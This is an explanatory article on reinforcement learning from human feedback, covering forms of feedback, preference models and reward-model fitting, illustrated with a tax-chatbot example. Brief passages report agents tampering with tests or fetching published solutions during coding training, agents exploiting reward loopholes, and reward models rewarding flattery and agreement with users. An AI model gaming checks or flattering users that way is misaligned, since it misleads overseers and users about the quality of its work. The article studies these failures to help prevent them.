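# Sources and forms of human feedback for training AI systems

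## How human feedback becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and a designer supplies a formula, the reward function, that scores each attempt. In a video game, the formula can be the points on the screen. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for a helpful reply to a question about tax. In RLHF, people say which behaviour they prefer, developers fit a model to these preferences, and the model's scores replace the formula as the reward. Developers have used RLHF to train ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

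*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons for training on human feedback. Hand-written reward functions tend to have loopholes. Some agents have collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and others have quit a game early to avoid a penalty. Imitating human experts avoids the need to write a reward function, but it requires experts, systems trained this way have difficulty surpassing them, and people often do not act as they would want a machine to act. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes much of the method's success to people finding it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

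### From an answer to a reward

A freelance illustrator who works in a spare room of her flat asks a tax-return chatbot whether she can deduct her rent. Suppose the law lets her deduct only the work room's share of the rent, and only if she uses the room for nothing else. The chatbot could give her answer A, which reads smoothly but wrongly tells her that the whole rent is a business cost and which box to put it in. Or it could give her answer B, which correctly tells her that probably only a share counts, depending on how she uses the room, and that she should check before she files. She follows one of the answers, and three months later the tax office accepts or rejects her return.

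The AI system being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that turns a situation into an action or an answer. Here the situation is the illustrator's question, and the policy is a language model that gives every possible answer some probability. It has already learnt to predict text and, usually, to imitate sample answers from human writers. It can therefore already write both A and B, and training on feedback changes how often it writes each.

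Developers then show some of the policy's outputs to *raters*, who may be hired workers or ordinary users. Each piece of feedback they record is a *label*. The most common label is a *comparison*, in which the rater reads A and B side by side and marks the better one. A rater with two minutes and no training in tax may well mark A.

The next step is to fit a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human labels to score any output in place of the raters. It usually starts as a language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Fitting adjusts the model until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers need a reward model because training produces too many outputs for people to grade. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, describes software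 that makes 16 trial attempts at a task and, if the pass rate falls within a set range, 128 more. That makes 144 answers to grade for one task, in runs that last thousands of training steps.

Reinforcement learning closes the loop. The software draws a question, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In the standard form the policy π is adjusted to maximise

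$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where x is the question, y the answer and r the reward model's score. The second term is a penalty. It measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the version that existed before this stage, and β sets the price of moving. Without a penalty the policy can wander into odd outputs that score well only because the reward model never met anything like them. Developers call this over-optimisation: the score rises while real quality falls.

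For one question, the best policy under this formula multiplies the old odds between two answers by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the tax chatbot used to write A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A one point higher. With β at 1, A's share rises from 50% to 73%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 88%. The calculation uses the reward scores, whether or not they favor the answer that is correct under tax law. If the raters preferred a smooth but wrong answer, training makes that answer more common, just as efficiently as it would have done for the right one.

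In practice, developers repeat the loop several times because labels work best on outputs from the current policy or a closely related one. Lambert attributes this to differences in how models write, and cites the Llama 2 project, which collected its preference data in 14 stages.

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy on the labels themselves. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, use the best-known of them, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For each comparison between a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, DPO lowers the loss

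$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bracket compares how much more probable the chosen answer has become with how much more probable the rejected one has become. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the policy doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.626. DPO is simpler to run than the full loop. What it gives up, on Kaufmann and colleagues' account of the two-stage design, is a reward model that developers can test by itself and can use to score outputs nobody has labelled.

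### A preference now or an outcome in three months

Developers usually combine comparisons from many raters into one dataset and treat them as if one person had given them all. The result is called *pooled preference data*. Nearly every label in it is an immediate rating, given before the rater acts on the answer or sees the results. The label is also relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on the screen, so a rater choosing between two wrong answers still produces a label that a model can learn from. In the illustrator's case, the label records only that A beat B on a first reading.

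*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' labels on complex and value-laden questions often express no genuine preference, and that developers should ask what the labels measure before, or at least while, they refine how to use them. Little published evidence is available to check this claim. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), which concerns safety testing in mental health, cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections did not report how often raters agreed. Agreement rates would answer only part of the question, since raters can agree that one response reads better and all be wrong about the facts.

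An *outcome report* is a statement, tied to one specific use of an AI system, of what happened afterwards. The illustrator's might say that she followed answer A and the tax office rejected her return. That is information no rater had. But the report has gaps of its own:

- She filed one return, so it covers one answer. Nobody learns what the office would have done with the other.
- The office ruled on the whole return, in which the rent was a single line.
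- An acceptance may only mean that no official looked closely.
- After three months the developer may have replaced the policy that wrote the answer.

Either kind of label can go through the same pipeline. If an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, a reward model fitted to enough such reports estimates the chance that the tax office accepts a return based on a given answer. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons estimates how raters would judge the answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to raise whichever score it is given. The two scores should rank answers in much the same way when raters can see everything that matters in an answer, such as whether a poem rhymes. They rank the answers to the rent question differently, and a policy trained on outcomes would move towards B, provided that enough people report back and officials catch the error often enough.

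### From live rewards to chatbots

In the earliest work, during the 2000s, people rewarded an agent directly while it acted, without a reward model of the modern kind. Kaufmann and colleagues trace this approach to Isbell and colleagues in 2001 and to TAMER, a method published by Knox and Stone in 2009. Researchers already had to decide how to interpret a person's reward. TAMER treats it as an estimate of how good an action is in the long run, assuming the agent goes on to behave optimally. COACH, a method from 2017, treats it as a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than the agent's current behaviour, so a trainer may praise a decent move early on but give no reward for the same move later. Giving live rewards is also demanding, because the trainer has to sit and watch the agent.

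In 2011, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently proposed inferring the goal from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better, instead of from numbers. They called this preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks. A person occasionally watched two short clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot and picked the one that looked better. A reward model learned from those choices and scored the behaviour the person never saw. The agents played many of the games competitively without access to the score, and in some games they did better than agents trained on it, apparently because the choices carried information that the score lacked. The person no longer had to watch constantly, which later made the method practical for systems that produce millions of outputs.

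OpenAI applied the method to text, first for continuing and summarising passages and then, in 2022, for InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. Contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its outputs to provide training data for the reward model. ChatGPT followed later that year. The 2017 paper had used the older term, and the name RLHF spread with these systems.

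### Where human labels stand in 2026

Human comparisons now supply only part of the reward in a large training run. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two other kinds of training alongside RLHF. In the first, a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs a software test. This *automatically checked reward* needs no human judgement per item and suits mathematics and code. In the second, a language model grades the answer against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and the software combines the grades into one score. Rubrics work for open-ended tasks that no program can check, but the score depends heavily on the grading model.

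Automatic checks can grade large numbers of coding tasks. Microsoft AI started from 102 million proposed code changes on the public site GitHub, kept those that came with tests and a description of the problem, and ended with 265,617 tasks that a machine can grade. People wrote most of the raw material, but for their own projects. Automatic grading still needed supervision, because some agents looked for the published solution on the internet or in the project's version history, and some tampered with the tests. A language model flagged suspicious attempts and people reviewed them.

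Developers have made different choices about how to reward helpfulness, safety and style, which no program can fully judge. Microsoft AI combines human preferences, AI judges and programmatic checks. Its reward model learns only from human preference data, supplied by annotators from several vendors. AI judges add feedback that developers can change without waiting for new labels. Programs check requirements that can be verified automatically, such as a request for fewer than ten words. They also limit the length of answers, which the AI judges' rubrics tend to increase. Human preference alone did not ensure safety. In one audit, the reward model gave a score of at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the answers that broke the company's safety policy. The designers therefore let a safety judge override the reward model and give the lowest reward to any answer that breaks the policy, however much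 people would like it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes moving further away from human labels. Its developers dropped the conventional reward model, wrote rubrics for hard-to-verify tasks, and trained the policy to judge its own answers using what they call a minimal set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) falls between the two. It uses rule-based checks for logic and code, and for open-ended tasks it uses a judge model that learns from preference pairs and compares each answer with a fixed reference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a judge trained only on synthetic judgements.

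AI labels are attractive partly because they cost less. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open models on human or AI-generated preference data, with equal spending on each. At every shared budget, from $100 to $1,000, the AI data did as well or better. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, and never did on summarising. The experiment is only indirect evidence about labelling, because AI models wrote the synthetic conversations as well as judging them. Another AI model also scored the final results. It agreed with two human annotators on 66% to 78% of a small sample, while the humans agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness items and 60% of the summaries. The result makes AI labels a sensible default for a small team that wants a generally better chatbot, but it is little help with a question like the illustrator's, where a smooth answer could mislead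 a judge model too.

Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown. Human labelling has not stopped, though. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs of its crowd workers.

Much human effort has moved from judging answers to defining what a good answer is. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", explains why. A program can tell whether code runs, but no objective test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write one. The article follows a former content marketer who joined several hundred people working for Mercor, a company that sells training data. They invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer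 to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Mercor says some 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Lambert likewise finds that, outside preference data, human work now goes mainly into writing prompts and tasks at the edge of what models can do.

Developers also still check everything else against human judgment. Microsoft AI compares its model with competitors' models in side-by-side human evaluations, and its *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes preference data as a direct signal of whether benchmark gains make the product better to use.

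The tax chatbot would draw on all of these sources. A program can check the arithmetic of the deduction. A judge model can check whether the answer mentions the condition about the work room, once a tax adviser has put that condition into a rubric. Raters can judge whether a worried freelancer could follow the answer. The tax office decides whether to accept the return, and the developer learns the outcome only if the illustrator, or someone acting for her, reports it.

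## Choosing what to ask people

Before collecting feedback on the tax chatbot, its developer has to decide what to ask people. A rater looking at answer A could give it a mark out of five, rewrite the sentence about the rent, or explain in her own words what bothers her. The developer can learn different things from each of these. Ten forms of feedback cover most of what developers collect or researchers have proposed.

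| Form | Question the person answers | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is this answer, from 1 to 5? | What this rater means by a 4; which of two answers with the same mark is better |
| Comparison | Which of these two answers is better? | How much better, why, and whether either is any good |
| Ranking | In what order would you put these four answers? | The distances between them; whether the top one is good enough to send |
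| Demonstration | What would you have written? | How bad the alternatives are; anything beyond the writer's own ability |
| Correction | What would you change in this answer? | Errors the editor missed; whether a fresh start would have been better |
| Description of features | Which properties make an answer good or bad? | How to weigh the properties in a given answer; properties nobody thought of |
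| Free text | What do you think of this answer? | A number to train on; what the person's silence on other points means |
| Step label | Is this step of the work correct? | Whether the step mattered to the result |
| Outcome report | What happened after you used the answer? | What another answer would have led to; which part of the answer made the difference |
| Behavioural trace | None. Software records that the user edited the answer, asked again or left | The reason: a user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up |

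A gap in the last column matters only if the developer needs what is missing. A comparison is enough for choosing between two wordings of a correct answer, because the developer doesn't need to know how good either is in absolute terms. But it is nearly useless for deciding whether the chatbot is fit to answer tax questions at all, since both answers may be wrong.

### Every label as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single way to interpret many of these forms. A person who gives feedback picks one option from a set of things she could have done, and she is more likely to pick options that lead to better behaviour. In symbols, the probability that she picks option c from the set C is

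$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here r is the reward she has in mind, which the developer wants to learn. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates each option into behaviour that a reward can score. Two answers need no translation, but a remark such as "too sure of itself" has to be translated into the answers that would satisfy it. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and it is unrelated to the β that sets the penalty for moving the policy during training. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from the modest assumption that people come within some fixed distance of the best option on average, and the formula assumes as little as possible beyond that.

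For a comparison, the set contains answers A and B. Suppose the rater's reward for B is two points higher than for A. With β at 1, she picks B with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. With β at 0.5, the probability is 73%. The developer uses the same model to infer her rewards from her choice. If he initially considers it equally likely that she values B two points above A or A two points above B, a single choice of B at β = 1 raises his confidence that she favours B from 50% to 88%.

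A correction can be modeled the same way, as a choice from a larger set. Suppose an editor can make one change to answer A, and she assigns the resulting answers these rewards: 0 if she leaves the text alone, 0 if she only tidies the style, 1 if she adds advice to check before filing, and 3 if she corrects the claim about the rent. With β at 1, the exponentials are 1, 1, 2.7 and 20.1, so she corrects the claim with probability 20.1/24.8, or 81%. Her edit is evidence that she prefers the new answer to the old one, and also that she valued this change more than the other changes she could have made. A more cautious developer can draw only the first conclusion and treat the edit as a comparison between the old text and the new.

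There is a case for caution, because nobody sees which options the editor considered. Suppose she has never heard of the rule about work rooms, so correcting the rent claim does not occur to her, and she tidies the style. The developer has two theories about her. One is that she has the rewards above, and the other is that she cares about style and would give 3 points to the tidying and none to the rent correction. If his software treats all four changes as available to her, her edit favours the style theory by about 20 to 1. If the software leaves out the rent correction, the ratio is only 4 to 1. The forum post *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* calls this mistake choice set misspecification and notes that the set a person really chose from is impossible to know. Comparisons largely avoid the problem, since the developer puts both options on the screen himself.

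The same reasoning applies to actions that hardly look like feedback. Someone who switches off a robot could have let it carry on, so the robot can treat being switched off as a choice of stopping there over finishing its plan. People tend to praise or punish an agent based on how its behaviour compares with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues interpret a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one. They also treat the type of feedback a person chooses as evidence, since someone who used the off switch could have offered a correction instead.

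Jeon and colleagues claim only that the formula covers many types of feedback, and outcome reports look like an exception. The tax office applies the law to a return and has no preference between chatbot answers. The only choice of the kind the formula describes is the illustrator's decision to send a report instead of keeping quiet, and that may reflect her mood more than the answer.

### How much one label can carry

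Thinking of labels as choices also puts a ceiling on what each one can convey. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A label with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits:

- a comparison has two values and carries at most 1 bit;
- a five-point rating carries at most 2.32 bits;
- a ranking of four answers has 24 possible orders and carries at most 4.58 bits.

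Free text has no fixed limit on how much information it can carry. If a user picks one of 16 equally likely remarks, the remark carries 4 bits. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of feedback with a robot arm. A user watched one movement and said something like "move farther from the stove". The software inferred that she would prefer a path farther from the stove to the one she saw, and to the paths she could have asked for with other remarks. In tests with people, this method earned subjective scores 23.9% higher than learning from comparisons and was 11.3% more time-efficient. These gains are useful but much smaller than the difference in information limits alone would suggest.

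Real labels carry less information than their format allows, partly because people do not use all the values equally. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate answers from 1 to 7, and about 80% of the ratings were above 4. A seven-point scale can carry up to 2.81 bits per rating, but with this distribution it carries at most about 2.4, even if raters make no mistakes.

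Mistakes cost far more. Suppose two raters compare the same pairs and agree 73% of the time. If they err independently and equally often, and each is right with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.73$$

This gives p ≈ 0.84. The information left in each comparison is

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\approx 0.36\ \text{bits}$$

so nearly two thirds of the ceiling is gone. In the choice formula, being right 84% of the time corresponds to a β times reward gap of 1.65. Halve the gap between the answers and the rater is right only about 70% of the time, which leaves 0.11 bits.

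People do seem to struggle with close pairs in this way. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 20 graduate students compare answers to a sample of 50 questions. Two students judged each pair, seeing the answers in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs, where the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 33.2% of hard pairs, where one model had written all the answers. The two-option calculation applies only roughly, because the students could also call a tie, but it gives about 0.60 bits for an easy pair and 0.26 for a hard one. Hard pairs also took longer in a timing test, at 10.4 minutes on average against 7.3. Hard pairs are the normal case in training, because developers mostly want labels on outputs of the current policy, which resemble each other.

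The equation for p has a second solution, 0.16, which is a serious weakness for the rent question. Two raters who are each wrong 84% of the time also agree on 73% of pairs, so the agreement rate cannot distinguish them from two good raters. If neither rater knows tax law, their errors are not independent either.

Other evidence counts against treating errors as random. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Such inconsistency might average out over many raters, but in a second dataset, where people scored how harmful requests were on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Collecting more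 labels of the same kind would not correct a systematic error.

### When ratings and comparisons conflict

If ratings and comparisons measured the same underlying reward, they would usually favour the same answer. Bansal and colleagues tested this on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small and now long-outdated language model. They collected human ratings of individual answers and human comparisons of the same answers in pairs, where raters could also judge the two equal. The ratings and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

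The conflict on nearly 60% of pairs is less serious than it sounds, because in 45% of all pairs one method produced a tie and the other a winner. That is bound to happen often when most ratings sit in the upper part of a seven-point scale. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is still about a third of the pairs in which both picked a winner. Guessing would have produced half. Ordinary disagreement between raters probably explains part of this, since a fourth rater's comparison matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie.

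The form of feedback also affected the evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People compared these picks with answers from a reference model. The comparison-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time, and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the rating-trained model came out ahead, but by less than one percentage point, which is too small a gap to be reliable. A developer who tests a chatbot only with the form of feedback used to train it still risks overestimating its quality.

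A newer test suggests that who gives the feedback matters more than the form it takes. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 business experts to judge six leading language models' answers to 413 questions about executive decisions. For each question, two experts scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against a checklist from the question's author, and ranked all six answers. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

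| Orders compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| One expert's ranking and the same expert's scores | 0.77 |
| One expert's ranking and the same expert's checklist marks | 0.67 |
| Two experts' rankings | 0.34 |
| Two experts' scores | 0.35 |
| Two experts' checklist marks | 0.43 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.77 means that the two orders agree on about 88% of pairs, and a tau of 0.34 means about 67%. The figure for a single expert may be too high, because someone who fills in all three forms for the same answers can easily keep them consistent. Experts agreed with each other most when they used the checklist. "Does the answer mention the works council?" leaves less room for taste than "How good is the reasoning?", so a developer who wants raters to agree can ask narrower questions before hiring more raters.

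Comparisons do have an advantage when raters use a scale differently. The clearest measurement comes from *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique, with five experts for each type of painting. The experts both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the rankings built from each expert's comparisons reached 0.795 and those built from ratings reached 0.697. The experts made over twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. However, comparisons alone could not show whether the best landscape was a 3 or a 5. To find out, the researchers used the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points and fitted the order from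 the comparisons around them. The margin may differ for chatbot answers, but the combination carries over easily. Many comparisons can put the answers in order, and a few careful ratings can show where in that order they become good enough.

AI judges show the same trade-off, and developers can cheaply rerun them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers separately gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, but it nearly always picked a winner when given the two together. Some of those winners reflect real differences. *PersEvalBench* (2026) used 403 pairs in which only one reply made proper use of the chatbot's information about the user. Separate scores tied on 35.9% of the pairs, while direct comparisons found the right reply 89.0% of the time. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges picked winners between answers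 whose scores barely differed, and often gave a different verdict when asked again. Feng and colleagues found the problem concentrated in close pairs. GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons favoured the same answer in 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. With both people and AI judges, developers can repeat some comparisons with the order swapped and treat a pair as a tie if the verdict keeps flipping.

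### Six forms in simulation

To test a wider range of forms, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, replaced the people with software. They used ten control environments: six in which a simulated body learns to run, hop, walk or swim, one with a robot arm, and three with cars in traffic. Each environment has a known true reward, so the software could compute the labels an ideal rater would give. The datasets held 10,000 segments of 50 steps each, or 10,000 clusters of similar situations and actions. The software produced six forms of feedback:

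- *Ratings* sorted segments into ten bands by their total reward.
- *Comparisons* picked the segment with the higher total and skipped near-ties.
- *Demonstrations* came from an expert agent, and the reward model learned to score them above random behaviour.
- *Corrections* showed the expert agent redoing a segment from the same starting point, and the software kept only those that improved on the original.
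- *Descriptions* gave the average true reward of a cluster.
- *Descriptive preferences* said which of two clusters had the higher average.

Metz and colleagues fitted a reward model to each form of feedback and trained a new agent on the model's scores. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. Comparisons, the standard choice, had no general advantage. In three environments, some forms produced agents as good as the expert. In others, such as the four-legged Ant, agents trained on any form of feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

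Descriptions probably did better than comparisons partly because the simulator revealed more about the true reward in each description. A simulated description gives the numerical reward for a single kind of moment. A comparison gives one bit about two stretches of 50 steps, and the reward model must infer which steps made the difference. Equal numbers of labels therefore did not provide equal amounts of information. Descriptive preferences allow a fairer test against comparisons, since they also report only which of two things is better, but like descriptions they concern single moments.

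Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the rewards behind the labels. Descriptions held up best against this noise. Reward models fitted to demonstrations matched the true reward less well to begin with than those fitted to ratings and comparisons, but the noise reduced their match less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

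A reward model that closely matched the true reward did not always produce a good agent. In the Ant task, the reward models matched the true reward closely, but the agents were mediocre. In the Humanoid task, which uses a simulated human body, agents came close to the expert even though their reward models matched the true reward poorly. A developer choosing between forms of feedback therefore needs to test the trained policies as well as check how well the reward models predict held-out labels.

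Simulation cannot show whether people can give these labels. No one can look at a cluster of joint angles and state its average reward, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. The software simulated neither fatigue nor misread instructions, and it produced corrections as quickly as comparisons. Its errors were random deviations from the true reward, whereas a rater who is misled by fluent writing errs in the same direction every time. None of the ten environments involved language. The results are a good reason to try other forms of feedback alongside comparisons, but they do not establish which form would work best for a chatbot.

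### Changing the question as training goes on

A developer can combine several forms of feedback. Metz and colleagues averaged the scores of all six reward models, one for each form. In one running task the combination did as well as the best single form, but in a walking task it did no better than the single forms did on average, and sometimes worse. Their early experiments suggest that a few well-chosen forms work better together than all six.

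Jeon and colleagues chose the forms of feedback one at a time. The choice formula predicts how a person would respond to each request under every reward function that is still plausible. Software can then calculate how much each request should narrow the possibilities on average and weigh that against the person's time. In their simulated tests, demonstrations were the best request early on, and comparisons were best later. Option sets help explain this. Someone who demonstrates a behaviour has chosen it over everything else she could have done, which rules out many reward functions at once. When only similar reward functions remain, a well-chosen comparison can distinguish between them.

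InstructGPT's developers followed the same order, collecting sample answers first and rankings afterwards. For the tax chatbot, an adviser would first write a few good answers about rent and work rooms. Once the chatbot reliably writes answers like B, another sample adds little. The developer learns more by showing the adviser two versions of B, one with the work-room condition in the first line and one with it in the last, and asking which she would rather a client read.

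## Collecting comparisons and fitting a reward model

When the adviser picks one of two versions of answer B, her choice becomes one row in a dataset, containing the question, the version she chose and the version she rejected. A reward model learns from many such rows, and how they are gathered affects what the model's scores mean.

### From questions to choices

The developer first chooses questions, which should resemble the ones the policy will answer during reinforcement learning. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that policies were much weaker when the reward model had learnt from a different mix of questions. For the tax chatbot, the developer would draw on real users' questions, including vague ones and ones that contain a mistake, such as which box to use to deduct the whole rent of a flat.

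The current policy then generates two or more answers to each question. The answers in a pair need to differ in ways the developer cares about. If every sampled answer accepts the user's mistake, raters can't choose one that corrects it.

Raters also need instructions that explain what "better" means. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes these instructions as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. For the rent question, a rater needs to know whether she may look up the law, how long she may spend, and whether to prefer a definite answer she cannot verify over a cautious one. If the instructions don't settle these points, each rater makes up her own rules and the dataset mixes them.

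Raters usually mark their preference on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint but kept only the winner of each pair when fitting the reward model. In a longer conversation, the chosen answer becomes part of the exchange and the rater continues from there.

Companies that sell labels deliver them in weekly batches. According to Lambert, the first weeks of a typical six-week contract are mainly for calibration, and buyers discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The developer can use those weeks to find pairs where raters interpreted the instructions differently, and then rewrite the instructions. Before fitting the reward model, the developer also sets aside some pairs to test it, preferably ones whose questions don't appear in the remaining pairs.

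### Turning choices into scores

Developers usually fit the reward model with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling*, the Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a hidden positive strength, and an answer's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is e^r, where r is the score, the formula becomes

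$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

This is Jeon and colleagues' choice formula for two options, with their β set to 1. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, that means lowering the loss

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A real reward model computes its score from billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, but two are enough to work through one update by hand. Suppose the model adds w₁ to the score if an answer sounds certain and w₂ if it states a condition. Answer A sounds certain and states no condition, while answer B states a condition and doesn't sound certain. At the start, w₁ is 0.2 and w₂ is 0.5.

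1. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.5, so the model gives A a σ(−0.3) = 43% chance of winning.
2. The rater picks A. The loss is −log 0.426 = 0.854.
3. The loss falls fastest if A's score rises and B's score falls, each in proportion to the model's error, 1 − 0.426 = 0.574.
4. With a step size of 0.5, each weight moves by 0.287. Now w₁ is 0.487 and w₂ is 0.213.
5. The model gives A a 57% chance of winning, and the loss has dropped to 0.565.

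Real training takes far smaller steps, so a single label would not reverse a ranking, but it would still have a side effect. Both weights apply to every question, so in this example every answer that sounds certain gained 0.287 points, and every answer that states a condition lost as much. The rater expressed no opinion on either property and may have picked A because she believed it.

Over many labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the share of raters who chose each answer. If 73% choose A, the gap between the scores is log(0.73/0.27), or about one point. If the penalty for moving the policy is β = 1, a chatbot that used to write A and B equally often would then write A 73% of the time. With a weaker penalty it would write A more often, so reinforcement learning can turn a moderate majority among raters into nearly uniform behaviour.

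The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to the rent question would change neither the predictions nor the loss. Comparisons can establish how far apart two answers are if raters have compared those answers or others much like them, but no particular score marks an answer as fit to send. The score reflects the consequences of an answer only as far as raters guessed them. It can also reflect reasons that the developer would not endorse. Lambert notes, for example, that the opening words of an answer can have an outsized influence on the choice. The reward model will score any text, and its scores for kinds of answer that no rater saw are extrapolations.

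### Length, tone and agreement

A developer can find out what a reward model responds to by changing one property of an answer and scoring it again. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one property while changing as little else as possible. Three people, four reward models and three AI judges evaluated each of 100 pairs per property. The models favoured the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

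The comparisons used to train the reward models were part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Any property that helps predict choices lowers the loss, so a reward model can come to rely on it whether or not raters cared about it. For lists, the reward models' scores also mostly matched people's preferences in the test. Jargon and vagueness are more worrying, because the scores conflicted with people's preferences on over half of those pairs.

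Developers have tried to remove reward models' bias toward long answers, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, where an answer can be padded without becoming wrong. Each model had to choose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which was given in a short version averaging 171 words and a long version averaging 477. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but much better when it was long. Several newer models picked the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long.

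Tone had a clearer effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when hedged. This bias could lower the score of answer B, which says "probably" because the law depends on facts the chatbot does not have.

Both faults were fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged a reward model's internal activity on hedged answers, subtracted the average for plain ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's later calculations. This reduced the penalty for hedging without significantly lowering overall accuracy, and the same method worked for length. The method failed for agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models scored it above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases,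 counting only questions they got right without the suggestion. Removing the apparent direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

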